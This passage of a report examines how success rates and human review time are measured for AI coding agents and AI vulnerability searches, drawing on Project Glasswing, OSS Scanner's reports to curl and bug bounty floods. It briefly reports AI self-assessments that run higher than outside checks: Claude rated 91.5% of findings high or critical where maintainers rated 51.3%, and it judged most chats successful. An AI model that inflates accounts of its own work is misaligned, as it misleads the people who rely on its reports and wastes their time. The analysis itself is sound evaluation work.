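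Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It used a stricter standard called *verified success*, which requires firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the request, or the user's confirmation. A model still decided whether the evidence was good enough.

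| User's knowledge of the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The choice of standard changes the success rate by a factor of about three for knowledgeable users and five for novices. The verified success rate is probably too low, because many people leave without running a test or saying they are satisfied. Counting partial successes overstates the labor replaced, since someone may have to finish the job.

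Knowing the subject mattered more than being a professional software developer. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for other users.

This is compatible with RAND's finding that Claude Code could solve security challenges without an expert user, because a flag gives the agent a clear goal and shows when it has finished. In ordinary sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Someone who cannot say what a good result looks like has more trouble directing an agent or checking its work.

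### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) holds AI agents to a standard closer to that of a paying client. It gives them real freelance projects that clients have paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 working at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

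The rise in the success rate greatly increases the time a client can spend reviewing an agent's work and still save labor. Suppose a project would take a professional 20 hours, and the client tries an agent once before hiring someone. At the 2025 success rate of 2.5%, the attempt saves labor on average only if the review takes less than half an hour. At 41.3%, the limit is more than eight hours. If the review takes two hours, an attempt loses an average of 1.5 hours at 2.5%, saves 2.2 hours at 21%, and saves 6.3 hours at 41.3%. Doubling the success rate from 21% nearly triples the saving because the review time stays the same.

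As in GDPval, usable work that is slightly worse than a professional's counts as a failure, so these figures understate what some clients would save. The score also counts projects instead of hours, so if agents succeed mainly on the shorter ones, they replace less than 41.3% of the labor.

### Where the evidence conflicts

In autumn 2025, the best agent met a professional standard on 2.5% of freelance projects, while Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of chats. Both figures can be right, because a chat is usually a smaller piece of work and the user can correct mistakes along the way. But they would lead to very different estimates of labor replaced.

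The measures are easier to compare for a single model. According to Anthropic, most of the November usage data came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR had also tested in two ways.

| Work | Who or what judged success | 50% horizon of Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Project maintainers | 8 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Automatic tests | 50 minutes |
| METR's own tasks | Automatic checkers | About 2 hours |
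| API records | Claude | 3.5 hours |
| Chat conversations | Claude | About 19 hours (extrapolated) |

The longest horizon is about 140 times the shortest. Only the comparison between maintainers and automatic tests isolates the effect of the judge, because both judged the same patches for the same problems. The other horizons also reflect different tasks, users' choices of what to attempt, and human help. An analyst should choose the figure whose conditions match the planned use. For code that an agent will submit to a mature project without human repair, the 8-minute figure is a much closer match than the 19-hour one.

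People's own estimates of how much AI helps them tend to be higher than timed results. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR was running its first trial at that time, and AI was slowing down the developers in it while they believed it was speeding them up. The survey covered different people, and the March 2025 estimate was about value instead of time, so the trial does not prove the respondents wrong. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

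Counts of finished work can mislead in the same direction. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line was as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work, even though they took longer. If the same inflation applied at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would still be about 5.4-fold.

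Respondents to METR's survey reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, than in their speed. One likely reason is that people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done, such as writing extra documentation or building a small tool for their own use. This work may be useful, but it replaces no expert's labor, so counting the hours an expert would need to do it would overstate the hours saved, even if every attempt had succeeded.

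## AI vulnerability searches in which every false alarm was counted

Announcements of vulnerabilities that AI has found in real software often list only the successes, which makes it impossible to estimate how long people spent on the false reports. Published counts from a few searches also include the false reports.

### A hundred runs on a known flaw

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on a vulnerability he had already found by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. The flaw was a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, which may let an attacker put other data there in the meantime. According to *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code that contained the whole flaw and ran the same prompt 100 times. The prompt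 told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws and to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm.

o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported nothing in 66, and 28 of its reports were false. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

The success rate per run was therefore 8%, but the precision was 22%, because 8 of the 36 reports a reader would have had to check were correct. The 66 runs that produced no report used a little computing and almost no human time. An analyst who treated all 92 unsuccessful runs as false alarms would overestimate the amount of reading by a factor of almost three.

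Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering every command that the file-sharing program accepts. In 100 runs on this larger input, o3 found the known flaw only once. But it also reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, which proved to be real.

He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1:50. He does not show the calculation, but two useful results in 100 runs would give roughly that figure. If he calculated it this way, the noise includes runs in which o3 reported nothing, and he had fewer false reports to read than the ratio suggests. If he meant 50 false reports for every true one, the precision was about 2%.

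Heelan could quickly recognize a correct report of the known flaw because he already knew the answer. Checking the report of the new flaw meant working out how two simultaneous connections could use the same piece of memory. A test on a known flaw can therefore measure precision well but underestimate review time.

False alarms can also make a reader miss something useful. Some of o3's reports on the known flaw explained why the obvious repair was not enough, and Heelan later realized that his own proposed repair had the same weakness. He doubted he would have read every report carefully enough to notice, given how many were false.

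The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The largest published count of candidate flaws comes from Anthropic's own searches.

### Project Glasswing, from candidates to patches

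Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 partners access to its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only this open-source work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the figures, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing what they found.

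According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the open-source scans had produced 23,019 candidates by May 22. A *candidate* is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the candidates high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, then assessed 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

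Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates rated high or critical and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate is reasonable if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. But the assessors had looked at only 28% of these candidates, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose them. If the firms began with the most convincing cases, the rate would be lower among the rest. The estimate is also of little use for judging the nearly 17,000 candidates with lower ratings, of which the firms had reviewed only about 150.

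An assessor first reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, the assessor checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the software's maintainers. The table compares the totals from May, given in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), with those from November 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its public dashboard.

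| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

On the dashboard, Anthropic calls independent human triage "the rate limiting step", and the totals support this. Between May and November, the firms reviewed about 190 candidates a week while Claude models produced about 640. The number of candidates that no firm had reviewed grew from about 21,000 to nearly 32,000. At the same pace, the firms would need more than three years to review those, even if the models found nothing new.

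The patched flaws make up 1.7% of the candidates, but this is not the success rate, because most candidates are still waiting for a check or for a fix from maintainers who have received them. A reasonable estimate would count the 6,009 flaws that the firms judged real and treat the unreviewed candidates as unknown.

In the 94.2% figure, Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the flaw exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because, for example, an attacker cannot normally reach the code. Anthropic's reason is that the firms judge a finding long before the maintainers decide what to do about it. It calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, although a slow one.

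Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything, so the 94.2% does not describe most of what they received. The dashboard warns that the unreviewed reports may contain false positives, and maintainers do the sorting that the firms would otherwise have done.

### VulnCheck's cross-check

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, published the harshest reading of these numbers. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity examines Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list of 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Garrity counted 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. Another 419 were marked as withdrawn, and about 1,650 as duplicates.

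Anthropic's total of 629 patched flaws is almost three times as high as Garrity's. KIberblick explains that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied, while Garrity counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". By Anthropic's measure, patches rose by 208 between September and November, from 421 to 629, compared with 15 by Garrity's. Anthropic's measure is better for judging how much software has become safer. By either measure, people have fixed only a small share of the flaws the models found.

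Garrity also asks how a search with so many duplicates can have a true positive rate above 90%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so most of the duplicates are evidence that Claude reported the same flaw more than once. Garrity suggests that the longer Anthropic holds on to findings, the more likely someone else is to report them first, but findings that match a previously known issue can appear among the withdrawn entries instead.

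Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in October Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The dashboard total for unreviewed reports was down to 3,225 in November because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had already received the duplicates, and anyone who read two reports of the same flaw still had to spend time working out that they matched.

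If every duplicate and withdrawn entry in the ledger were among the 6,009 findings that the firms judged real, removing them would leave about 3,900 distinct findings out of 6,376 reviewed, or 62%. This is a rough lower limit, and the true figure is probably higher because many of those entries never went through the firms. Even at 62%, reviewers would need only 1.6 reviews on average to confirm each distinct flaw.

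Claude's severity ratings are less reliable than its judgment of whether a flaw exists. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An organization that used Claude's ratings to decide which findings to read first would therefore read many less serious ones early.

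Other critics object that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the lack of detail a big problem and found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. Anthropic's main reply is that the security industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that attackers cannot use it while maintainers prepare a fix. For each ledger entry, Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of the finding, which will let outsiders verify that Anthropic has not since changed the details. This answers part of the objection, but a fingerprint cannot show whether a finding is correct.

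Companies using one of Anthropic's security products patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were repairing their own code, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, found 2,000 bugs in its own software, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Garrity calls AI a valuable tool for finding vulnerabilities. He mainly disputes how much the published record supports Anthropic's claims.

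### One set of reports, two success rates

The definition of success matters even more when reports go straight to maintainers. In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends them the results without human review. *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as a fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

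Before the launch, professional security testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings that an early version had produced for 48 projects. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. By this check, 99% of the findings were real and 88% met the disclosure criteria.

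A month later, the maintainers of curl, a program and code library for transferring data with billions of installations, got a very different result. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, lead developer Stenberg (2026) describes receiving 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. The maintainers agreed that 5 were vulnerabilities. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and 3 not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

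Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 5 (11%) described a vulnerability. An analyst estimating how much debugging the scanner replaced would reduce the gross estimate by 9%, while one estimating how much vulnerability research it replaced would reduce it by 89%. The same 45 verdicts therefore give labor estimates that differ by a factor of about eight.

Both definitions are reasonable. Stenberg says curl joined the program willingly because bug reports help improve the software. But he also finds that AI systems tend to report problems no user has ever run into, some of which are unlikely to cause trouble in practice. Fixing 36 such bugs is useful, but curl might never have paid an expert to look for them.

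The gap between 88% and 11% has several likely causes. The professional testers checked only findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, whereas it had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings low and one medium. The curl maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they rejected some reports they might have accepted a year earlier. Maintainers also know how people use their software, so they can more easily dismiss a flaw that appears only under an absurd combination of settings.

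Two earlier AI-assisted examinations of curl also found few vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *curl up 2026 summary* that the first Mythos scan found one low-severity problem. The scan had produced five claims, and Garrity lists the other four as one ordinary bug and three false positives. In June, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg reports in *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026) that this work produced 22 issues, one of which the project treated as a confirmed vulnerability.

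| Search of curl | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real problems | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, first scan | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 | 3 |
| Trail of Bits | 22 | 1 (5%) | Bugs and unclear documentation | "A few" |
| OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 | 4 |

These numbers are too small to rank the three searches. The Trail of Bits list also contained issues of varying severity rather than claimed vulnerabilities, so its 5% is not quite a precision. The shares are probably low partly because experts and automated tools have examined curl for years. A less carefully tested program would have more serious flaws left to find.

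Counting findings also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a dangerous one. Stenberg credits an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner with finding one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, separately from the batch of 45. A malicious server could use the flaw to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although this would be extremely difficult in practice. As of May 2026, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, so one such finding may well have mattered more to the project than all five confirmed flaws in the November batch.

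### Hours of checking for each valid finding

None of these counts includes the time people spent on each report, so an estimate of labor has to assume it. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessing and understanding an issue takes hours to days. He also quotes a figure of 30 minutes per finding from the security vendor Contrast Security. The table applies the formula for human time per valid finding to Heelan's experiment and the curl batch, first at 30 minutes per report and then at two hours, the low end of Stenberg's range. It assumes that true and false reports take equally long to check.

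| Search and definition of success | Reports read per success | At 30 minutes each | At two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan, 3,300 lines of code | 4.5 | 2.3 hours | 9 hours |
| Heelan, if 50 reports are false for each true one | 51 | 25.5 hours | 102 hours |
| OSS Scanner on curl, vulnerabilities only | 9 | 4.5 hours | 18 hours |
| OSS Scanner on curl, vulnerabilities and bugs | 1.1 | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours |

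If Heelan could dismiss a false report in 10 minutes and still spent 30 on a true one, the time in the first row would fall to about 65 minutes and the time in the second to just under nine hours. Faster dismissals would probably help curl less. Stenberg says that higher-quality reports take more time, and most of the curl reports described something real. To reject one, a maintainer had to understand the problem and then decide that an attacker could not exploit it.

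At two hours per report, the curl batch took 90 hours to check. If an expert working unaided would need ten hours to find each valid flaw, the scanner replaced 410 hours of searching and saved 320 after checking, with ordinary bugs included. If only vulnerabilities count, it replaced 50 hours of searching, 40 fewer than the checking took. The scanner would break even on vulnerabilities alone if each took an expert 18 hours to find. That is quite possible in such a well-tested program, since the Trail of Bits engineer found only one in a whole week, apparently with AI help. Ordinary bugs may take less time to find than vulnerabilities, so the estimated saving of 320 hours is more likely to be too high than too low.

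In Contrast Security's example, scanning a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Triaging them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. In the passage Stenberg quotes, the company does not say how many findings were valid. If 90% were, triage would cost about $40 per valid finding, and at curl's rate of 11%, about $325.

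Checking can take a lot of labor even when few findings are false alarms. The outside firms needed 1.06 reviews for each Glasswing finding that they judged real, so false alarms added only 6% to the number of reviews. But if a review takes two hours, the nearly 32,000 candidates that no firm has reviewed would take about 63,000 hours, or 35 years for one full-time reviewer.

### Reproducers and filters

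A *reproducer*, also called a proof of concept, is a file or small program that triggers a reported flaw. The recipient can run it to see whether the software crashes or misbehaves. In his October talk, Stenberg described an early AI-written report that cited a nonexistent function and included a made-up record of a crash. Requiring a reproducer would have exposed the report as false without anyone having to study the code.

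Reproducers were once a difficult part of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg says AI systems now often produce good ones from a prompt or two. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, as saying a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done" because an engineer can verify it right away. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database, accept bug reports from AI agents but require a reproducible test case.

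All 45 findings in the curl batch came with reproducers, and more than nine in ten described a real problem, but most were not vulnerabilities. So someone who knows the software still has to decide whether anyone would create the conditions that trigger the problem, and whether an attacker would gain anything by it.

An organization can also use AI to discard weak reports before anyone reads them. Suppose such a filter had removed 90% of the 28 false reports in Heelan's first test and kept all eight correct ones. About three false reports would have remained, and precision would have risen from 22% to 74%. At 30 minutes per report, the reading time for each correct report would have fallen from 2.3 hours to 40 minutes. With 50 false reports for every correct one, the same filter would have cut that time from 25.5 hours to three. Heelan wrote in reply to a comment on his article that a model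 could produce 99% nonsense without causing a problem, as long as there was a way to verify its results.

KIberblick combines both methods in a small search of its own. It checked 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, attached reproducible evidence, and reported them all. Maintainers have fixed 80%, compared with 12% of the findings Anthropic has reported. The comparison overstates KIberblick's advantage, because maintainers can handle a small batch more easily and Anthropic sent many of its reports recently. KIberblick also acknowledges that checking each finding takes time and limits how many it can send.

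The most favorable case is Mozilla's work on the Firefox web browser. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects reports of AI security research, quotes Mozilla as saying that AI-written bug reports had been a burden because prompting a model to find a "problem" costs almost nothing, while responding to it is slow and expensive. Mozilla says this changed within a few months, partly because the models improved and partly because its engineers learned to run them in ways that filtered out the noise.

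Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

Mozilla had advantages that curl lacked. It ran the search itself, so it could adjust the filter whenever too many bad reports got through. It had paid engineers who knew the code and could judge whether a flaw mattered. The model's attempts also ran into Firefox's existing layers of protection, which gave Mozilla evidence about what an attacker could achieve.

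The precision of the search cannot be calculated from the fixes alone, because they leave out the candidates that Mozilla's filters and engineers rejected. But the fixes do show that people confirmed and repaired hundreds of real flaws in a short time. At its 2025 pace, Mozilla would have needed almost 20 months to fix as many security bugs as it fixed in April. Its engineers did not have less work as a result. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else" to keep up with what the AI finds.

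## Bug bounty programs and maintainers flooded with AI-written reports

Mozilla's engineers decided how many AI findings they had to read, but most open-source maintainers don't have that control because anyone can send them a report.

### What happens to one report

For most of the past seven years, curl has taken reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other organizations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's seven-person security team handled each report. A member replied within an hour on average. Several members then studied the code, tested any reproducer and questioned the sender, which took from hours to several days. The team closed most reports because there was no security problem, and moved ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker.

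If a report was valid, the team then agreed on a severity with the sender, wrote a patch, identified the affected versions and the change that had introduced the flaw, and warned Linux distributors about a week before the release. It also wrote a public advisory and assigned a *CVE* number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalog of vulnerabilities. After closing any report, valid or not, the team published the whole exchange.

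*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of labor in total. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take all of that time. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote.

Convincing false reports take longer to reject. Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, from January 2024, compares two. The sender of the first said that Google's chatbot Bard had helped find a leak of secret information. The claim was so confused that Stenberg closed the report quickly. The second was a neat, detailed account of a memory error, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, questioned the sender repeatedly, and did not close the report until that afternoon.

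Duplicate reports add to the work. HackerOne finds them especially common in open-source projects, where many people run similar AI tools on the same public code.

### curl's reports from 2019 to 2026

curl began paying for vulnerabilities through HackerOne in April 2019. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) were vulnerabilities and 77 (19%) were mostly ordinary bugs. In the first half of 2025, only about 5% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed about a fifth of the reports as *AI slop*, meaning worthless AI-written material, and suspected AI in many others. By early 2026 he put the share of real vulnerabilities at one in 20 or 30, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

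The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub, which hosts its code. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the project left GitHub because it emailed the full text of confidential reports to the team and offered no way to publish invalid ones.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
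|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415, or about 1.7 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| February 2026, on GitHub | 8 | 1 report |
| March to May 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate, reaching more than 1 a day | 15–16% (as of April) |
| July 2026 | None accepted | – |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not stated |
| Week ending November 21, 2026 | 8 | None |

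The reports did improve in spring. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that slop had stopped being a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Among the reports that were not vulnerabilities, more described ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg's blog, ordinary bugs made up about 43% of all reports earlier in the year. Counting vulnerabilities as well, about 58% of reports described a real problem, compared with 34% before 2024.

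The curl team's total workload still rose. If each report took 3.5 hours of labor (three to four people for an hour each), checking the three or four reports that arrived each week by September 2025 took about 12 hours. With 5% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, the team worked 70 hours per confirmed vulnerability. At seven reports a week, with 15% confirmed, the time per vulnerability fell to 23 hours, but the weekly total rose to almost 25.

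If the better reports took twice as long to judge, the team would have spent 49 hours a week, four times as much as in 2025, and 47 hours per vulnerability. The time per report would have to triple to cancel the whole gain in precision. Stenberg hasn't published how long reports take to judge, but he says higher-quality ones take longer. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he complains that every report is now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

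Real findings also require patches and advisories. In May, Stenberg, who normally works about 50 hours a week, was spending almost all his working days on security reports. Halfway to the next release, the team already had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to document. Stenberg's wife was worried about his health, and he had the same concern for his colleagues.

In July the project accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes this as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed waiting contributions and worked on parts of the code they had neglected. Stenberg ignored the one report that someone emailed anyway. No emergency came up, and paying customers kept their usual support. It is unknown whether attackers benefited, since a flaw that nobody could report in July may have stayed open longer.

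Stenberg expected a rush of delayed reports in August, but *Daniel's week* (August 14, 2026) describes the number as still rather low. Some senders may have lost interest during the pause. But *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) says that about ten reports a day arrived over one weekend and the following days, and that he spent most of that week sorting them. At 3.5 hours each, they would have taken 35 hours of labor a day. A team of mostly part-time maintainers could not have kept that up, so it must have spent less time on each report or fallen behind.

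### Minutes for the sender, hours for the team

AI-written reports can shift work from senders to maintainers. Suppose a sender spends ten minutes on each report, including the prompt, and the maintainers again spend 3.5 hours of labor. An expert working without AI would need 40 hours to find one vulnerability.

| For each confirmed vulnerability | 5% confirmed | 15% confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 20 | 6.7 |
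| Sender's time | 3.3 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Maintainers' time | 70 hours | 23.3 hours |
| Total | 73.3 hours | 24.4 hours |

Counting only the sender's time, AI saves more than 36 hours in both cases. Without AI, the two sides together would have spent 43.5 hours, including the maintainers' 3.5 hours on the expert's report. Counting both sides' time, AI therefore adds about 30 hours of work per vulnerability at 5% precision and saves about 19 at 15%. With AI, the maintainers do more than 95% of the work in both cases.

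The sender could do some of the checking. Suppose they spent an hour on each of the 20 draft reports in the first case, discarding three-quarters of the false ones and keeping the true one. The maintainers would receive about six reports instead of 20, with a precision of 17%. The sender would spend 20 hours and save the maintainers 50, because several people would otherwise have spent an hour each on every discarded report.

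Rewards give a careless sender little reason to check reports before submitting them. curl used to pay between $500 for a minor vulnerability and $10,000 for a critical one. At 5% precision and the lowest reward, each report would earn an average of $25, or $150 an hour for someone sending six reports an hour. Spending another hour checking each report would cut that to about $21 an hour. Checking would also protect the sender's reputation on the platform, but someone who can open a new account may not care.

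The checking can easily cost more than the reward. Contrast Security's example, in which triage cost about 400 times as much as the AI scan, assumes that an engineer's time costs about $72 an hour. At that rate, the maintainers' 70 hours would cost about $5,000 per vulnerability, and their 23 hours about $1,700. By July 2025, curl's program had paid for 81 vulnerabilities, at an average of about $1,100 each. Contrast's figures are a vendor's illustration. In its example, one company pays for both the scan and the triage, whereas the sender of a bug bounty report pays only for the scan.

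### Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty program for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still considers reports sent before that date, may accept some others through its cloud program, and has promised an update in early 2027.

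Google's statement contains no counts, so the program's precision cannot be calculated from it, and it describes only the submissions that Google considered automated. Three weeks later, Stenberg wrote that invented reports to curl had practically disappeared since spring, but Google's statement shows that this recovery was not universal. One possible reason for the difference is that Google was still paying rewards and curl was not, but the two programs also cover very different software.

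HackerOne has the largest published counts. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports 46,947 submissions across the platform in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid and exploitable, the same share as before. Valid reports therefore rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 a month, and other reports from about 20,000 to 35,200. If each of the other reports took half an hour to reject, their increase would add about 7,600 hours of work a month.

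In its annual report, HackerOne (2026) says that its customers fixed only about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier. It also says that the backlog of valid reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though organizations were fixing critical flaws 61% faster. Many organizations would therefore have more work than they could handle even if every report were valid. HackerOne sells triage and repair services, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the backlog.

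The same annual report includes a survey of 111 security leaders, who said that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. This figure should not be used directly as review time, because the survey may have measured how long a report waits for a verdict, which can be much longer than the time people spend working on it.

*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) describes a conference talk about Microsoft's queue of bug reports, which had grown tenfold to around 10,000 submissions a month. An engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had fallen to 24% from a peak of 42%. Even at 24%, Microsoft would spend at least 2,400 hours a month on such reports, the equivalent of about 15 full-time engineers. With a tenth of the submissions, a 42% rate would have required only 420 hours, at an hour each.

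Ellis, who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, says that obvious junk takes little effort to close and that most of the effort goes into plausible reports that turn out to be wrong. Bugcrowd's process put avoiding the rejection of real vulnerabilities ahead of almost everything else, so triagers gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which worked while plausible false reports were rare.

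Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks of March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Gülen (2026), in *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports*, quotes the head of Cosmos Labs, a cryptocurrency software company, as saying that submissions had risen by 900%, to between 20 and 50 a day, with many more valid reports as well as invalid ones.

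### Why rejected reports are a poor measure of AI ability

These rejection rates cover only the reports people chose to send. A skilled user can discard hundreds of bad results before reporting anything, while a careless one can submit the model's first answer. Maintainers don't see the discarded results or the number of attempts, so their confirmation rate cannot be used as p, the success rate of an attempt.

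Rewards add to the problem by attracting people who hope for a lucky payment, as they did before AI. The security company Sophos reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that it has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 submissions it has received since late 2017. curl's rate before 2024 was similar, at 15%. A program that confirms 15–25% of AI-assisted reports may therefore have roughly the same precision as before, but with many more reports.

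Some senders submit reports just to get the triage verdicts. Bugcrowd linked several offending accounts to security firms that appeared to be training AI systems. The firms sent low-detail reports from multiple accounts and used the verdicts to teach their models what counts as a valid finding. Even a rejected report is useful to such a firm, and Bugcrowd's staff do the checking that the firm would otherwise have to pay for. Bugcrowd prohibits this. It also traced bad reports to novices relying on AI.

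Maintainers often have to guess whether a sender used AI. Stenberg looks for excessive politeness, perfect English, bulleted lists and great length, but he has noted that people with limited English may use AI only to translate a valid finding. Counts of "AI reports" based on such signs can miss good AI reports that a person rewrote and include human findings that a model polished.

Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, asks people who send it vulnerability reports whether they used AI. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) reports that the share of reports involving AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by spring. Wordfence pays the same whether or not the researcher used AI, so senders have little reason to lie. But the 66% would include anyone who used AI, whether to explain one function or to do all the work.

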